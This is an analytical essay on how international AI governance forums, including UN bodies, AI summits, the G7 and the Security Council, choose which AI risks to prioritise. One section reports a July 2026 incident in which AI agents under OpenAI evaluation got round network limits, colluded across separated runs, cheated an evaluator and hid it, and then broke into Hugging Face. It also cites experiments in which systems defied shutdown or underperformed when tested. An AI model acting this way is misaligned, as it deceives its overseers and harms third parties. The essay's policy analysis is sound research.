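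Egriselda López, the Co-Chair from El Salvador, told reporters that the Summary and the Panel's report would serve as a foundation for the common understandings that governments are to seek in 2027. Frontier risks are not currently on the list, so a government that wants them included in those understandings will have to add them.

### The written consultation

Before the meeting, governments, organisations and individuals sent the Co-Chairs 1,532 written submissions. IT-Online, a South African news site, reported at the opening that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight were also high priorities, as were AI's social and economic implications. More than 500 submissions included requests for the process to continue after July.

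The details considerably weaken this evidence that a body run by all governments will put the AI divide ahead of safety, though at face value it is some of the best there is.

The size of the gap is unknown because the UN's FAQ, IT-Online, and Tanner and colleagues, who repeat the result, do not give the number of governments that replied or the margin by which capacity-building led. If every UN member had sent one submission, governments would account for 193 of the 1,532, or 13%. Aneja and Gupta report that civil society sent more submissions than any other group and that more than half of the total came from Asia and Africa. The preference for safety is therefore unlikely to have come only from Western organisations, but the figures do not break down each type of organisation by region.

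The form did not ask for a ranking either. As the submission from the OECD (2026) shows, it asked respondents to choose up to four of the seven themes. "First" therefore probably means "chosen most often". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 governments and 400 civil-society groups reply:

| Respondents | Chose capacity-building | Chose safety |
|---|---|---|
| 100 governments | 90 (90%) | 85 (85%) |
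| 400 civil-society groups | 310 (78%) | 320 (80%) |

These replies would match the reported result that governments put capacity-building first and civil society put safety first, even though governments would have chosen safety more often than civil society did. Nobody can rule this out without the real counts.

Putting safety first also does not necessarily mean asking for action on frontier risks. CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and GNI, an alliance on digital rights, jointly asked the Dialogue to "move beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" when it discusses AI safety, and to give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy (CCG and GNI, 2026). CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, put human rights and transparency under the heading of AI safety. GSA (2026), a civil-society coalition from the Global South, asked for "red lines" on AI because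 of risks to rights and democracy, and for money for capacity-building. Some of those who put safety first in their submissions may therefore have been asking for less attention to biological weapons.

The consultation allows a useful comparison between kinds of respondent, because everyone answered the same form for the same meeting. If the reported split is real, it matters who speaks for a country as well as which countries take part. A government that wants more discussion of safety at the UN might gain as much by giving non-governmental groups a larger role as by recruiting other governments. But governments will agree the common understandings in 2027, so their ranking of priorities matters more.

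### A numerical map of 15 instruments

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro tried to measure the whole field by coding 15 AI governance instruments and institutions from public documents (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*). They chose prominent examples from four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, universal bodies, regional strategies of the Global South, and Chinese-led initiatives. The 15 are a small selection, since an earlier inventory had found more than a hundred AI governance bodies.

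The coders gave each instrument a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of seven families of principles. Five of these enter an "orientation" index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means a text leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score means it leans towards sovereignty and development. A body's breadth runs from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for universal membership. A separate development score, from 0 to 2, measures emphasis on closing the global divide. The formalization score gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

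| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth | Development | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| BRICS statement | +2.0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |
| UNESCO Recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
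| Guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations | 0.0 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |
| Seoul summit declaration | −0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit declaration | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 |
| OECD principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 4 |
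| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 | 5 |

All eight Western and like-minded instruments have negative scores, and none gets the top mark for development, which six of the other seven get. The UN bodies are open to all but sit nearer the middle of the orientation scale, because they combine development with human rights. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap as an organisation that puts development first and is open to every state without a test of values. Only China's own 2023 initiative shares that position on their map, and it is a declaration with no organisation behind it.

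Guey and colleagues wrote before countries signed WAICO's founding agreement, so WAICO's formalization score of 1 is out of date. They also predicted that WAICO would set no political condition for membership and would attract mainly developing countries that are absent from Western-led bodies. The agreement and the August 2026 membership list largely fit those predictions.

The index is a poor guide to which risks governments act on, because it adds rights and safety together and its safety mark does not separate frontier risks from other dangers. A text wholly about human rights and a text wholly about biological weapons would each score −1. The G7 process, whose code lists weapons and self-copying models, has the same score as the Council of Europe's human rights convention. The network of testing institutes, which works only on advanced AI, has the same score as the OECD principles.

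The formula is also lopsided. It counts three families as positive and two as negative, so scores can range from −2 to +3, and a text that gave full emphasis to all five would score +1 rather than zero. An unranked list of every member's concerns, which is what consensus usually produces, would therefore fall on the development side.

Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they imposed the two axes on the data and that other readers might mark some cases differently. They did not test whether independent coders would agree, which they call a natural next step. Changing one disputed mark can move an instrument by half a point, which is the gap between the Seoul declaration and the UN Dialogue. They also coded WAICO from a founding statement but several of its rivals from negotiated legal texts. Founders usually describe a new organisation more broadly than lawyers do, so Guey and colleagues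 tried to limit the effect by using each body's statement of purpose.

Marks for emphasis also do not capture differences in meaning, so a coder could reasonably give full marks to two texts that define transparency differently. At the safety session in Geneva, Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, described an attempt to match AI rules across jurisdictions. He said that under one international standard, transparency means that a developer can explain how a model works, while under the EU AI Act it means that the developer can produce evidence such as system logs.

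Even taken at face value, the scores give only modest support to the idea that broad membership goes with a development agenda. Across all 15 cases, the correlation between breadth and orientation is about 0.5 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Without WAICO and the 2023 Chinese initiative, it falls to about 0.26. Who belongs to a club seems to matter much more than how small it is. The BRICS statement and the Council of Europe convention have the same breadth, 0.40, but are 3.5 points apart in orientation.

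### Self-selection

Even a strong correlation between forum and agenda would not show that the forum affected the agenda, because states with similar priorities tend to form clubs together. Guey and colleagues make this point about the Global Partnership on AI, which its founders built around shared democratic values. States join it because they already hold those values. Guey and colleagues expect the same of WAICO, and write that if few countries belong to both bodies, the reason will be self-selection rather than formal exclusion.

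The G7 code could therefore have come about in several ways. The seven governments may already have been worried about AI and weapons, and would have written much the same text at any private meeting. The G7's narrow focus on advanced systems may have kept other subjects out. Or discussion within the G7 may have persuaded some governments that had no strong view before. The code would look the same in all three cases, but the forum influenced it only in the last two.

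Forums matter even when governments self-select into them. A few governments, like the four states in the earlier club of seven, can write a text in a club that they could not get through a universal body, even if the club changes nobody's mind. But if they chose the club for that reason, their agenda determined their choice of forum, rather than the reverse.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by a UN advisory body, found that seven countries took part in every AI governance initiative it sampled. Eight Western and like-minded texts with similar scores therefore largely repeat the views of the same governments, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence.

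Comparing texts adopted by the same members avoids some of this. The same 193 states adopted Resolutions 78/265 and 78/311 within four months, so a difference in membership cannot explain why one is about safe and trustworthy systems and the other about capacity-building. The obvious difference is the sponsor, which fits the argument that whoever drafts a text can shift its priorities within limits set by the members. But two resolutions are a small sample, and they are not independent. China's diplomats may have left safety out of 78/311 because the Assembly had already dealt with it in March.

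In Geneva, Iida offered the universal body the OECD principles and the G7 code, which Japan had helped to write in clubs. He added that Japan was comparing the Hiroshima framework with one from Southeast Asia and had found far more similarities than gaps. This is weak evidence that governments take their priorities from one forum to another, because the moderator had asked him which existing instruments countries could build on.

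There are also signs that forums with different members can arrive at similar lists of risks. Tanner and colleagues report on a private discussion in July 2026 among participants in a forum on AI cooperation, who saw the treatment of AI risks converging across institutions. The participants partly credited two major scientific reports, one of them from the UN's Panel, which both cover biosecurity, cyberattacks, job losses and deepfakes. This was an impression drawn from anonymous remarks, not a count of what governments had adopted, but official texts from the same summer do show a similar priority on children. Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, called for a safer digital environment for children at their June meeting in Évian, France. Three weeks later, the Co-Chairs of the Geneva meeting, which was open to every UN member, also singled out children.

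Better evidence would come from comparing what one government says about the same danger in two forums in the same month, or a forum's texts before and after it admits new members. Texts from before and after a change of host could also be compared, and the AI summits have changed hosts several times.

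## How the agenda of one forum changes over time

If the choice of forum settled the agenda in advance, a forum with a stable membership would address much the same risks each year. The AI summits, the G7 and the United Nations each provide a rough test of this. The summits change hosts, the G7 has kept the same seven member states, and the UN's 193 members saw a serious AI incident in mid-2026.

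### Four AI summits

| Summit and title | Host's aims | Who came | Frontier risks in the main texts | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023: AI Safety Summit | Agreement on the risks of frontier AI, and a leading role for Britain in managing them | About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society, with China among the governments | Central: signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
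| Seoul, May 2024: AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | A small group of leaders by video, then a wider group of ministers | Detailed in the ministers' statement, brief in the leaders' declaration | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, February 2025: AI Action Summit | Investment, AI in the public interest, jobs, trust and global governance | More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries | Slight: general support for safe AI and a reference to the earlier summits | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or Britain |
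| New Delhi, February 2026: AI Impact Summit | A stronger voice for the Global South and wider access to AI | Delegations from over 100 countries, and a large public exhibition | Slight: general support for secure and trustworthy AI | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China |

Oweke gives a similar account in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*. He credits Bletchley with creating a shared vocabulary for frontier risks and describes Paris as a shift from safety to investment and adoption. Oweke is a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, and used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

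The overall trend in the table fits the claim about membership better than the individual steps do. The number of signatories roughly tripled while the passages on frontier risks shrank.

The agenda grew between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, although the group did not. Only ten countries and the EU joined the leaders' declaration in Seoul. South Korea, which co-hosted with Britain, had added innovation and inclusivity to the programme. This took little attention away from frontier risks, which the ministers described more precisely than the Bletchley signatories had. They wrote about AI that helps non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and about systems that escape human oversight through deception or by copying themselves.

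The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, also included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. This is only weak evidence that developing countries will accept a text on frontier risks, because the declaration was not binding and also covered fairness and help for developing countries.

Much changed at once between Seoul and Paris. France invited far more countries, and both Britain and the United States had new governments. The change of government in Washington cannot explain why safety lost its place in the title, because France had chosen the title and the five working themes in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025.

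The change of government in Washington helps explain who signed. In his Paris speech, Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States refused to sign the final statement. Britain also refused, but its government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A Conservative prime minister had hosted the Bletchley summit, and a Labour government now wanted more on security, so the change of party in London seems to have mattered much less than the one in Washington.

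One year after the Paris summit, the same US administration signed the New Delhi declaration, which more countries had joined than the Paris statement. Its objections in Paris were therefore not to the presence of many developing countries.

The effect of the wider invitations is hard to separate from the host's influence, because the host writes the guest list. France wanted a summit about jobs, culture and investment as well as safety, and it invited the people such a summit needed, so the long guest list was partly a result of the new agenda. Comparing only summits with equally long guest lists would therefore understate the host's influence, because choosing the guests is one of the ways hosts exert it.

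Switzerland's 2027 summit in Geneva may provide a better test. Oweke reports early indications that it will again focus on safety and security. He was writing before July 2026, so these indications cannot be a response to that month's incident. If Switzerland keeps the guest list as broad as India's and frontier risks still return to the main text, wide invitations were probably not the reason those risks had been left out.

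### The G7 from Hiroshima to Évian

No state joined or left the G7 between 2023 and 2026, so changes in membership cannot explain changes in its agenda. Its 2023 Hiroshima code included the detailed list of frontier risks described above. By the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the subject had almost disappeared.

In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) reviewed what the leaders produced at the summit. The main text, a statement on "AI for prosperity", was mostly about growth and competitiveness. Its flagship projects were a "GovAI Grand Challenge" to speed up the use of AI in government and a roadmap to help smaller firms adopt it. Canada and Britain also agreed a partnership between their AI safety institutes, but only bilaterally.

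Of the seven national leaders at the 2023 summit in Hiroshima, only Emmanuel Macron of France and Giorgia Meloni of Italy were still in office for the 2025 summit in Kananaskis. The party in power had changed in the United States, Britain and Germany. Canada had replaced Japan as host, and its new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that June that he wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits.

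Shamir and Khullar see Kananaskis as part of a wider trend. By mid-2025 the European Commission had withdrawn its proposed AI liability directive, the US government had repealed the previous administration's limits on chip exports, and Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Governments had made these choices at home, and the G7 agenda seems to have followed them, roughly as one would expect when leaders can put anything they like on it.

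The change came partly because leaders had less reason to spend their own time on a subject that officials elsewhere were already handling. The code already existed by 2025, and in February of that year the OECD opened a scheme under which companies report how they apply it. But this does not explain why leaders chose economic projects over any of the further steps Shamir and Khullar considered easy, such as joint research on how to evaluate dangerous capabilities.

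The G7 also helps with the summit series, because it shows roughly what happened to frontier risks over the same period in a group that did not grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone measured the share of each forum's AI texts devoted to frontier risks:

| Forum | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, many more participants | 60% | 10% | −50 points |
| G7, same members | 70% | 30% | −40 points |

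The longer guest list explains only part of the summits' 50-point fall, because the G7 fell by 40 points without adding any members. If the summits would have followed the G7's path without expanding, the guest list accounts for the remaining 10 points. That assumption is uncertain because each forum had its own hosts, and the real shares may be quite different. But looking only at the summits would still overstate the guest list's effect, since something other than new members moved governments in both forums away from frontier risks between 2023 and 2025.

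France chaired the G7 in 2026, and at Évian the leaders called for a safer digital environment for children, a cause Macron had been campaigning for in France. This looks like another case of a host taking a domestic priority to its club. We cannot infer from the call where frontier risks ranked, since leaders can add a paragraph on children without removing anything else. The meeting also took place a few weeks before the events that brought loss of control into the news, so it is not evidence of how the G7 responded to them.

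### The July 2026 incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision.

The attack came at the end of a longer episode. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, agents in OpenAI's training and evaluations had been getting round network restrictions since May. They communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel based this account on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by the non-profit research organisation METR, and wider research.

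The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives two interpretations of this in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The ordinary one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The other, which the Panel considers more serious, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Better network controls would largely solve the problem if the first interpretation fully explains what happened, but if the second is right, they might fail against a more capable agent that understood them. The Panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might occur.

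The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, and the first Global Dialogue followed within a week. Both came just before the attack, and the same UN bodies acted again in September, so researchers can compare their agendas before and after it.

### The Scientific Panel before and after

Loss of control was already a prominent subject in the preliminary report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that scientists cannot guarantee that agents will follow instructions. The Panel cited laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also described models that recognise when they are being tested, and so might hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly.

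The Panel was also concerned that AI companies use AI to write much of their new code, reportedly 75%. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the Panel wrote that it also makes loss of control more likely, because people find it harder to control a system that may eventually outsmart them. The Panel was more tentative about biological and chemical weapons. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise such weapons require, but the Panel said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about the actual extent of the danger.

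The report also covers many other subjects. The Panel organised its main evidence under eight headings. One is about agents, and three others are about the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, its uneven results and the AI divide. The headings give only a rough idea of priorities, because frontier risks also appear under the one on measurement. Still, a delegate could have cited the report in Geneva in support of almost any of the Dialogue's seven themes.

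At the launch, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, warned that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" (quoted in Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The governments met five days later, and the four areas of convergence that the Co-Chairs reported did not include frontier risks.

In September the Panel chose the Hugging Face incident as the subject of its first thematic brief, which it published on 21 September as world leaders arrived in New York. Its 40 members and its mandate had not changed since July, and it would not have written the brief without the incident. This is the clearest case of an event changing what a UN body worked on. Bengio explained the difference by saying that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in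 a real system, not a laboratory".

The Panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which at the UN is the Security Council's responsibility.

### The Security Council on 23 September

The Security Council is in effect a club inside a universal organisation. It has 15 members. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States are permanent members, and each can veto a resolution. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The presidency rotates monthly in alphabetical order, and the member holding it can call a meeting on a subject of its choice.

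Presidents have used this freedom to put quite different AI risks before much the same body. Britain held the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised an informal meeting on hate speech in December 2023. South Korea chose AI as the subject of a debate during its presidency in September 2025. Secretary-General Guterres concentrated on military uses at that debate and renewed his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

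France held the Security Council presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting of ministers on frontier risks. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The subject was not entirely new to the Council, which had heard from a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic in 2023.

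The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face all spoke. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to:

- ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons;
- set common standards for testing models;
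- improve methods of evaluation and verification;
- create an international system for reporting serious incidents.

Amodei also told the members that misuse by terrorists and loss of control were important enough for the Security Council, not only for ministries of economy or information technology, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* (2026). France needed a similar argument to bring AI within the Council's remit. It said that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that they could use for harm.

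The remit may have influenced how France spoke, because a government that wants to discuss AI in a body responsible for international peace has to present it as a threat to peace. But the remit cannot explain why France moved frontier risks to the top. It was the same in September 2025, when France's delegate called AI the major technological revolution of the century and spoke of its use for the common good, according to the UN record. A new government cannot explain the change either, since Macron was president on both occasions and had also hosted the Paris summit. The events of the summer are a more plausible reason, although France was only one speaker among many in 2025 and had more control over the subject as Council president.

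The incident clearly influenced the choice of speakers, since Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was invited to describe how his company had fought off the attack. Yet Asharq Al-Awsat reports that he saw the greatest danger in the unequal distribution of powerful AI between attackers and defenders, large companies and everyone else, and strong states and the rest. Altman also warned about concentrated power, alongside loss of control. In the same session, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo said that developing countries must not be mere users of technology designed elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Even when an incident puts AI on the programme, speakers still connect it to the risk they already care about most.

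The five permanent members remained divided. Britain and France called for international action, and China for stronger regulation and emergency arrangements. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that AI's rapid advance was no reason to limit it with new global governance structures, as RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported. The session ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development.

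The Council's rules help explain how it could discuss the subject without acting on it. Its agenda is a procedural matter, decided by nine votes with no veto. A resolution also needs nine votes, but any permanent member can veto it. France could therefore hold the meeting even if Washington objected, but a resolution creating the kind of structure Kratsios rejected would probably have failed. Nobody seems to have tried to pass one, and briefings often end without the Council adopting any text.

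The American position also limits how much can be attributed to the incident. An American company's agents had attacked another company, and on the day of the session Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics portal in June. The US government still opposed global rules, and The Straits Times reported that Trump dismissed AI risks as a "hoax". Yet during the same visit by world leaders to the United States, his government reached a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents. This suggests that it objected more to the forum and the form of the rules than to any cooperation on the subject.

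### From five delegations to 128

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Debate, the General Assembly's yearly round of speeches by national leaders, mentioned AI. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The share of speakers mentioning AI rose from under 3% to 66%. Nearly all of these speakers represent UN member states, whose number did not change.

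The figure is good evidence that a universal body can take up a new subject quickly, but poor evidence about the effect of the July incident. The earlier debate took place in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the four years between the two counts also brought new products, summits and UN negotiations. Comparing 2022 with 2026 doesn't show how much of the increase came before the incident. If 110 delegations had already mentioned AI in 2025, the incident could account for at most a small part of the increase, but if only 40 had, it might account for most of it.

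The count also doesn't measure concern about frontier risks, since a leader who asked for a data centre and one who warned of human extinction would each add one to the total. Khalilur Rahman, the foreign minister of Bangladesh, who chaired the debate, said that many speakers had been concerned with how AI is governed, including who gains from it, who is exposed to its dangers and who must answer for the damage. The UN's summary of the speeches grouped control, accountability and equitable access together. Control had clearly become one of the main subjects, but speakers were still raising access as well.

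Guterres came closer to a ranking when, days before the session, he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and growing inequality as three existential threats. He had already asked for common baselines for frontier systems at the Global Dialogue in July, so his concern predated the incident, though the incident may have brought him a larger audience. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported that both the industry and the UN warned around the time of the Council session that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control.

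### How much weight membership carries

On this evidence, a forum's membership is a weak guide to which risk it will put first in a given year. The same seven states wrote the most detailed list of frontier risks in 2023 and almost ignored the subject in 2025. The host's plans explain the change of subject in the summit series at least as well as the guest list does. The Security Council has moved from hate speech to autonomous weapons to loss of control as its presidents changed. The host's influence is often hard to separate from that of national politics, because a government brings its domestic priorities when it takes the chair.

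Events probably affect what a forum discusses more than what it adopts. The July incident changed the Scientific Panel's work and very likely the Council's programme within ten weeks, but neither body gained any power to make OpenAI or its competitors change their behaviour. The preliminary report had warned of much the same behaviour before the attack without a comparable effect on the Global Dialogue, so an actual case outside a laboratory seems to have mattered more than the evidence alone.

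A forum's membership has more influence than its host on what can pass. A host can persuade governments to discuss loss of control, but it cannot sign for them, and the United States can refuse a summit declaration or veto a Security Council resolution whoever chairs the meeting. A change of US government has therefore affected several forums at once, while a change in a country with fewer AI companies and no veto would usually affect only the forum it was hosting.

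None of these comparisons varies only the membership, so they cannot rule out that universal bodies tend to focus on the AI divide over the longer term. The second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, will come closer to a proper test of whether events change the agenda, because it has the same members and seven themes as the first, but delegates will now know about Hugging Face. But the Co-Chairs will also change, and one will come from South Korea, which has already hosted an AI summit and brought AI to the Security Council.

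## How leading powers choose among forums

A government that cannot get a risk onto one forum's agenda can take it to another forum or found a new one. Governments rarely admit to choosing a forum because of the risks it will prioritise. To explain a state's choice, an analyst therefore has to compare the reason the state gave with the risks that gained priority as a result, and those risks always have to be inferred.

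### Shopping, shifting and founding

Political scientists and lawyers distinguish three strategies. One is *forum shopping*, which Marc Busch studied in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (2007). A country with a complaint against a regional trade partner can often bring it under the regional agreement or at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Busch argued that the country considers precedent as well as which panel is likelier to rule in its favour. Other governments can cite a WTO ruling against any member, including the country that won it. A country with policies similar to those it is challenging may therefore prefer a narrower regional victory, or not bring a case at all.

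AI forums don't issue rulings, but diplomats reuse wording from one text in the next. By Busch's logic, a government should put a phrase in a General Assembly resolution if it wants the phrase to spread, and keep it inside a club if it fears that outcome.

Laurence Helfer described *regime shifting* in a 2004 article of that name. States that dislike one forum's rules move the rule-making to another. This is more ambitious than seeking a good result in a single case. In *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), Julia Morse and Robert Keohane added *competitive regime creation*, in which dissatisfied states create a new institution.

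| Strategy | What the state does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forum shopping | Takes an issue to whichever existing forum will treat it best | Access to at least two forums that can handle the issue and would treat it differently |
| Regime shifting | Moves rule-making to another existing forum to change rules made elsewhere | A second forum with a suitable remit and friendlier members or voting rules, and allies who will follow |
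| Competitive regime creation | Founds an institution to contest existing rules or membership | Little hope of reforming the existing bodies, no other forum that would serve as well, and partners, money and staff |

Morse and Keohane count a case as regime shifting or competitive regime creation only if the challenger's rules or practices also conflict with those of the existing institution or significantly change them. A new body that only adds training courses would not qualify.

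### Why many forums may favour powerful states

In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued that powerful states benefit from having many separate institutions and work to keep them separate. These states negotiate narrow agreements, so weaker states cannot trade support on one subject for concessions on another. They prefer one-off or infrequent meetings, which give weaker states little time to build lasting coalitions, and they avoid creating officials or courts with independent authority. If a forum becomes too responsive to weaker states, the powerful ones move to another or create one. The resulting fragmentation looks like an accident of history, so it is hard to blame anyone for it.

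Some of this fits the Global Dialogue, which meets for two days a year and has no budget of its own. Tanner and colleagues report that its current mandate covers only one more session. But the General Assembly set these terms without a vote, and the resolution does not show which governments insisted on them.

Daniel Drezner similarly argued in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009) that adding institutions can move world politics away from rules and back towards power. When one institution covers a subject, everyone can see which rule applies and who has broken it. When several do, a state can appeal to whichever text suits it, and working out how the texts interact takes lawyers and diplomats that poor states lack.

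The option of leaving a forum can change its text even if nobody leaves. On the earlier scale, 0 means a forum gives all its attention to the AI divide and 10 means it gives all its attention to frontier risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the status quo is 2, the median member of a universal body has an ideal of 3, and a leading power has an ideal of 9 and could get a text at 7 in a club.

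- Without the club, the power's only alternative is the status quo. It accepts the universal body's text at 3, because 3 is closer to 9 than 2 is.
- With the club, the power stays only for a text at 7 or higher. The median member would lose 4 points by agreeing to 7, and it does so if the power's participation is worth more than that, perhaps because most leading AI companies are based there.
- If the power's participation is worth only 2 points to the median member, the universal body keeps its text at 3 and the power goes to its club.

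In the second case, the club has moved the universal body's text by 4 points without ever meeting. An observer would see no forum shopping and a universal body that cared about frontier risks, so counting actual departures understates the advantage of powerful states.

Companies also choose among forums. Cihon and colleagues noticed in 2020 that leading AI firms had joined the OECD's expert group but did not seem to give the same priority to UN meetings such as the Internet Governance Forum. This matters most for frontier risks, because the firms hold much of the evidence about them.

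### Intellectual property and the trade talks

The standard historical example is patents and copyright. Developing countries had raised the subject in the UN Conference on Trade and Development, where they wanted easier access to foreign technology. Cihon and colleagues recount that developed states tried to push it to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), and later moved it into the trade talks despite developing states' protests.

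Developing countries held a majority in WIPO, a UN agency in which each member has one vote. In the early 1980s they tried to loosen the main patent treaty, and the talks ended in deadlock. The United States, the European Community and Japan then put intellectual property on the agenda of the trade round that began in 1986. In trade talks they could offer concessions in return, such as better access to their markets for textiles and farm goods, and the United States could threaten sanctions against countries that held out. The round produced the TRIPS agreement of 1994, which sets minimum standards of protection for WTO members and lets governments enforce them through trade retaliation.

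Many of the same developing countries took part in both forums, so differences in membership explain little of the result. The trade talks covered more subjects, which allowed bargains across them, and had stronger enforcement. The move from UNCTAD to the trade talks also shifted the priority from poor countries' lack of technology to unauthorised copying.

For AI, the nearest equivalent of market access is access to advanced chips and models. A government that controls these can offer or withhold access in almost any forum.

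### The United States

The United States has changed its preferred forum several times since 2019. It first blocked a Canadian and French plan for an international panel on AI, which Cihon and colleagues call a US veto at the G7. Officials in the first Trump administration said the panel would duplicate the OECD's work and could burden companies with unnecessary rules.

In May 2020 the same administration joined the plan's successor, the Global Partnership on AI. By then the plan's backers had tied it to the OECD, whose AI principles the United States had already endorsed. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, presented the Partnership, which was based on shared democratic values, as a way for democracies to counter China's use of technology against civil liberties. In line with that reason, the choice appears to have favoured action on surveillance and other abuses of rights.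 The Partnership's first expert working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, innovation and the future of work, and none was dedicated to frontier risks.

President Biden's administration chose the General Assembly in March 2024 for resolution 78/265, on safe and trustworthy AI. It said it wanted a worldwide consensus, and more than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored the text. The resolution covered only civilian systems. For military AI, the administration had launched a political declaration in 2023, which states could join by endorsing a text the United States had drafted. The administration plausibly took civilian AI to the General Assembly because it wanted other states to adopt its vocabulary, and kept military AI in a club because many UN members wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. That would be forum shopping of the kind Busch described, but American officials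 did not give this as their reason.

Trump's second administration turned against the UN. Kratsios, by then the White House science adviser, told a UN debate in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. One month earlier, the United States had allowed the General Assembly to adopt resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution created a panel that may not recommend policy and a meeting that cannot make binding decisions. Neither is close to centralised control, so Kratsios's objection makes more sense as a warning about what the UN might build next.

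In February 2026 the United States opposed the Assembly's appointment of the Scientific Panel's members. An American diplomat called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 states did not vote.

This vote did not clearly favour any one risk. The Panel covers the AI divide and children's safety as well as loss of control, so a weaker Panel would have meant less evidence on all of them. The American position was probably closer to wanting less international action on every risk, which the scale from 0 to 10 cannot represent. The vote also shows a limit to what a leading power gains by opting out, since the Panel went ahead and seven months later published a brief on the behaviour of an American company's agents.

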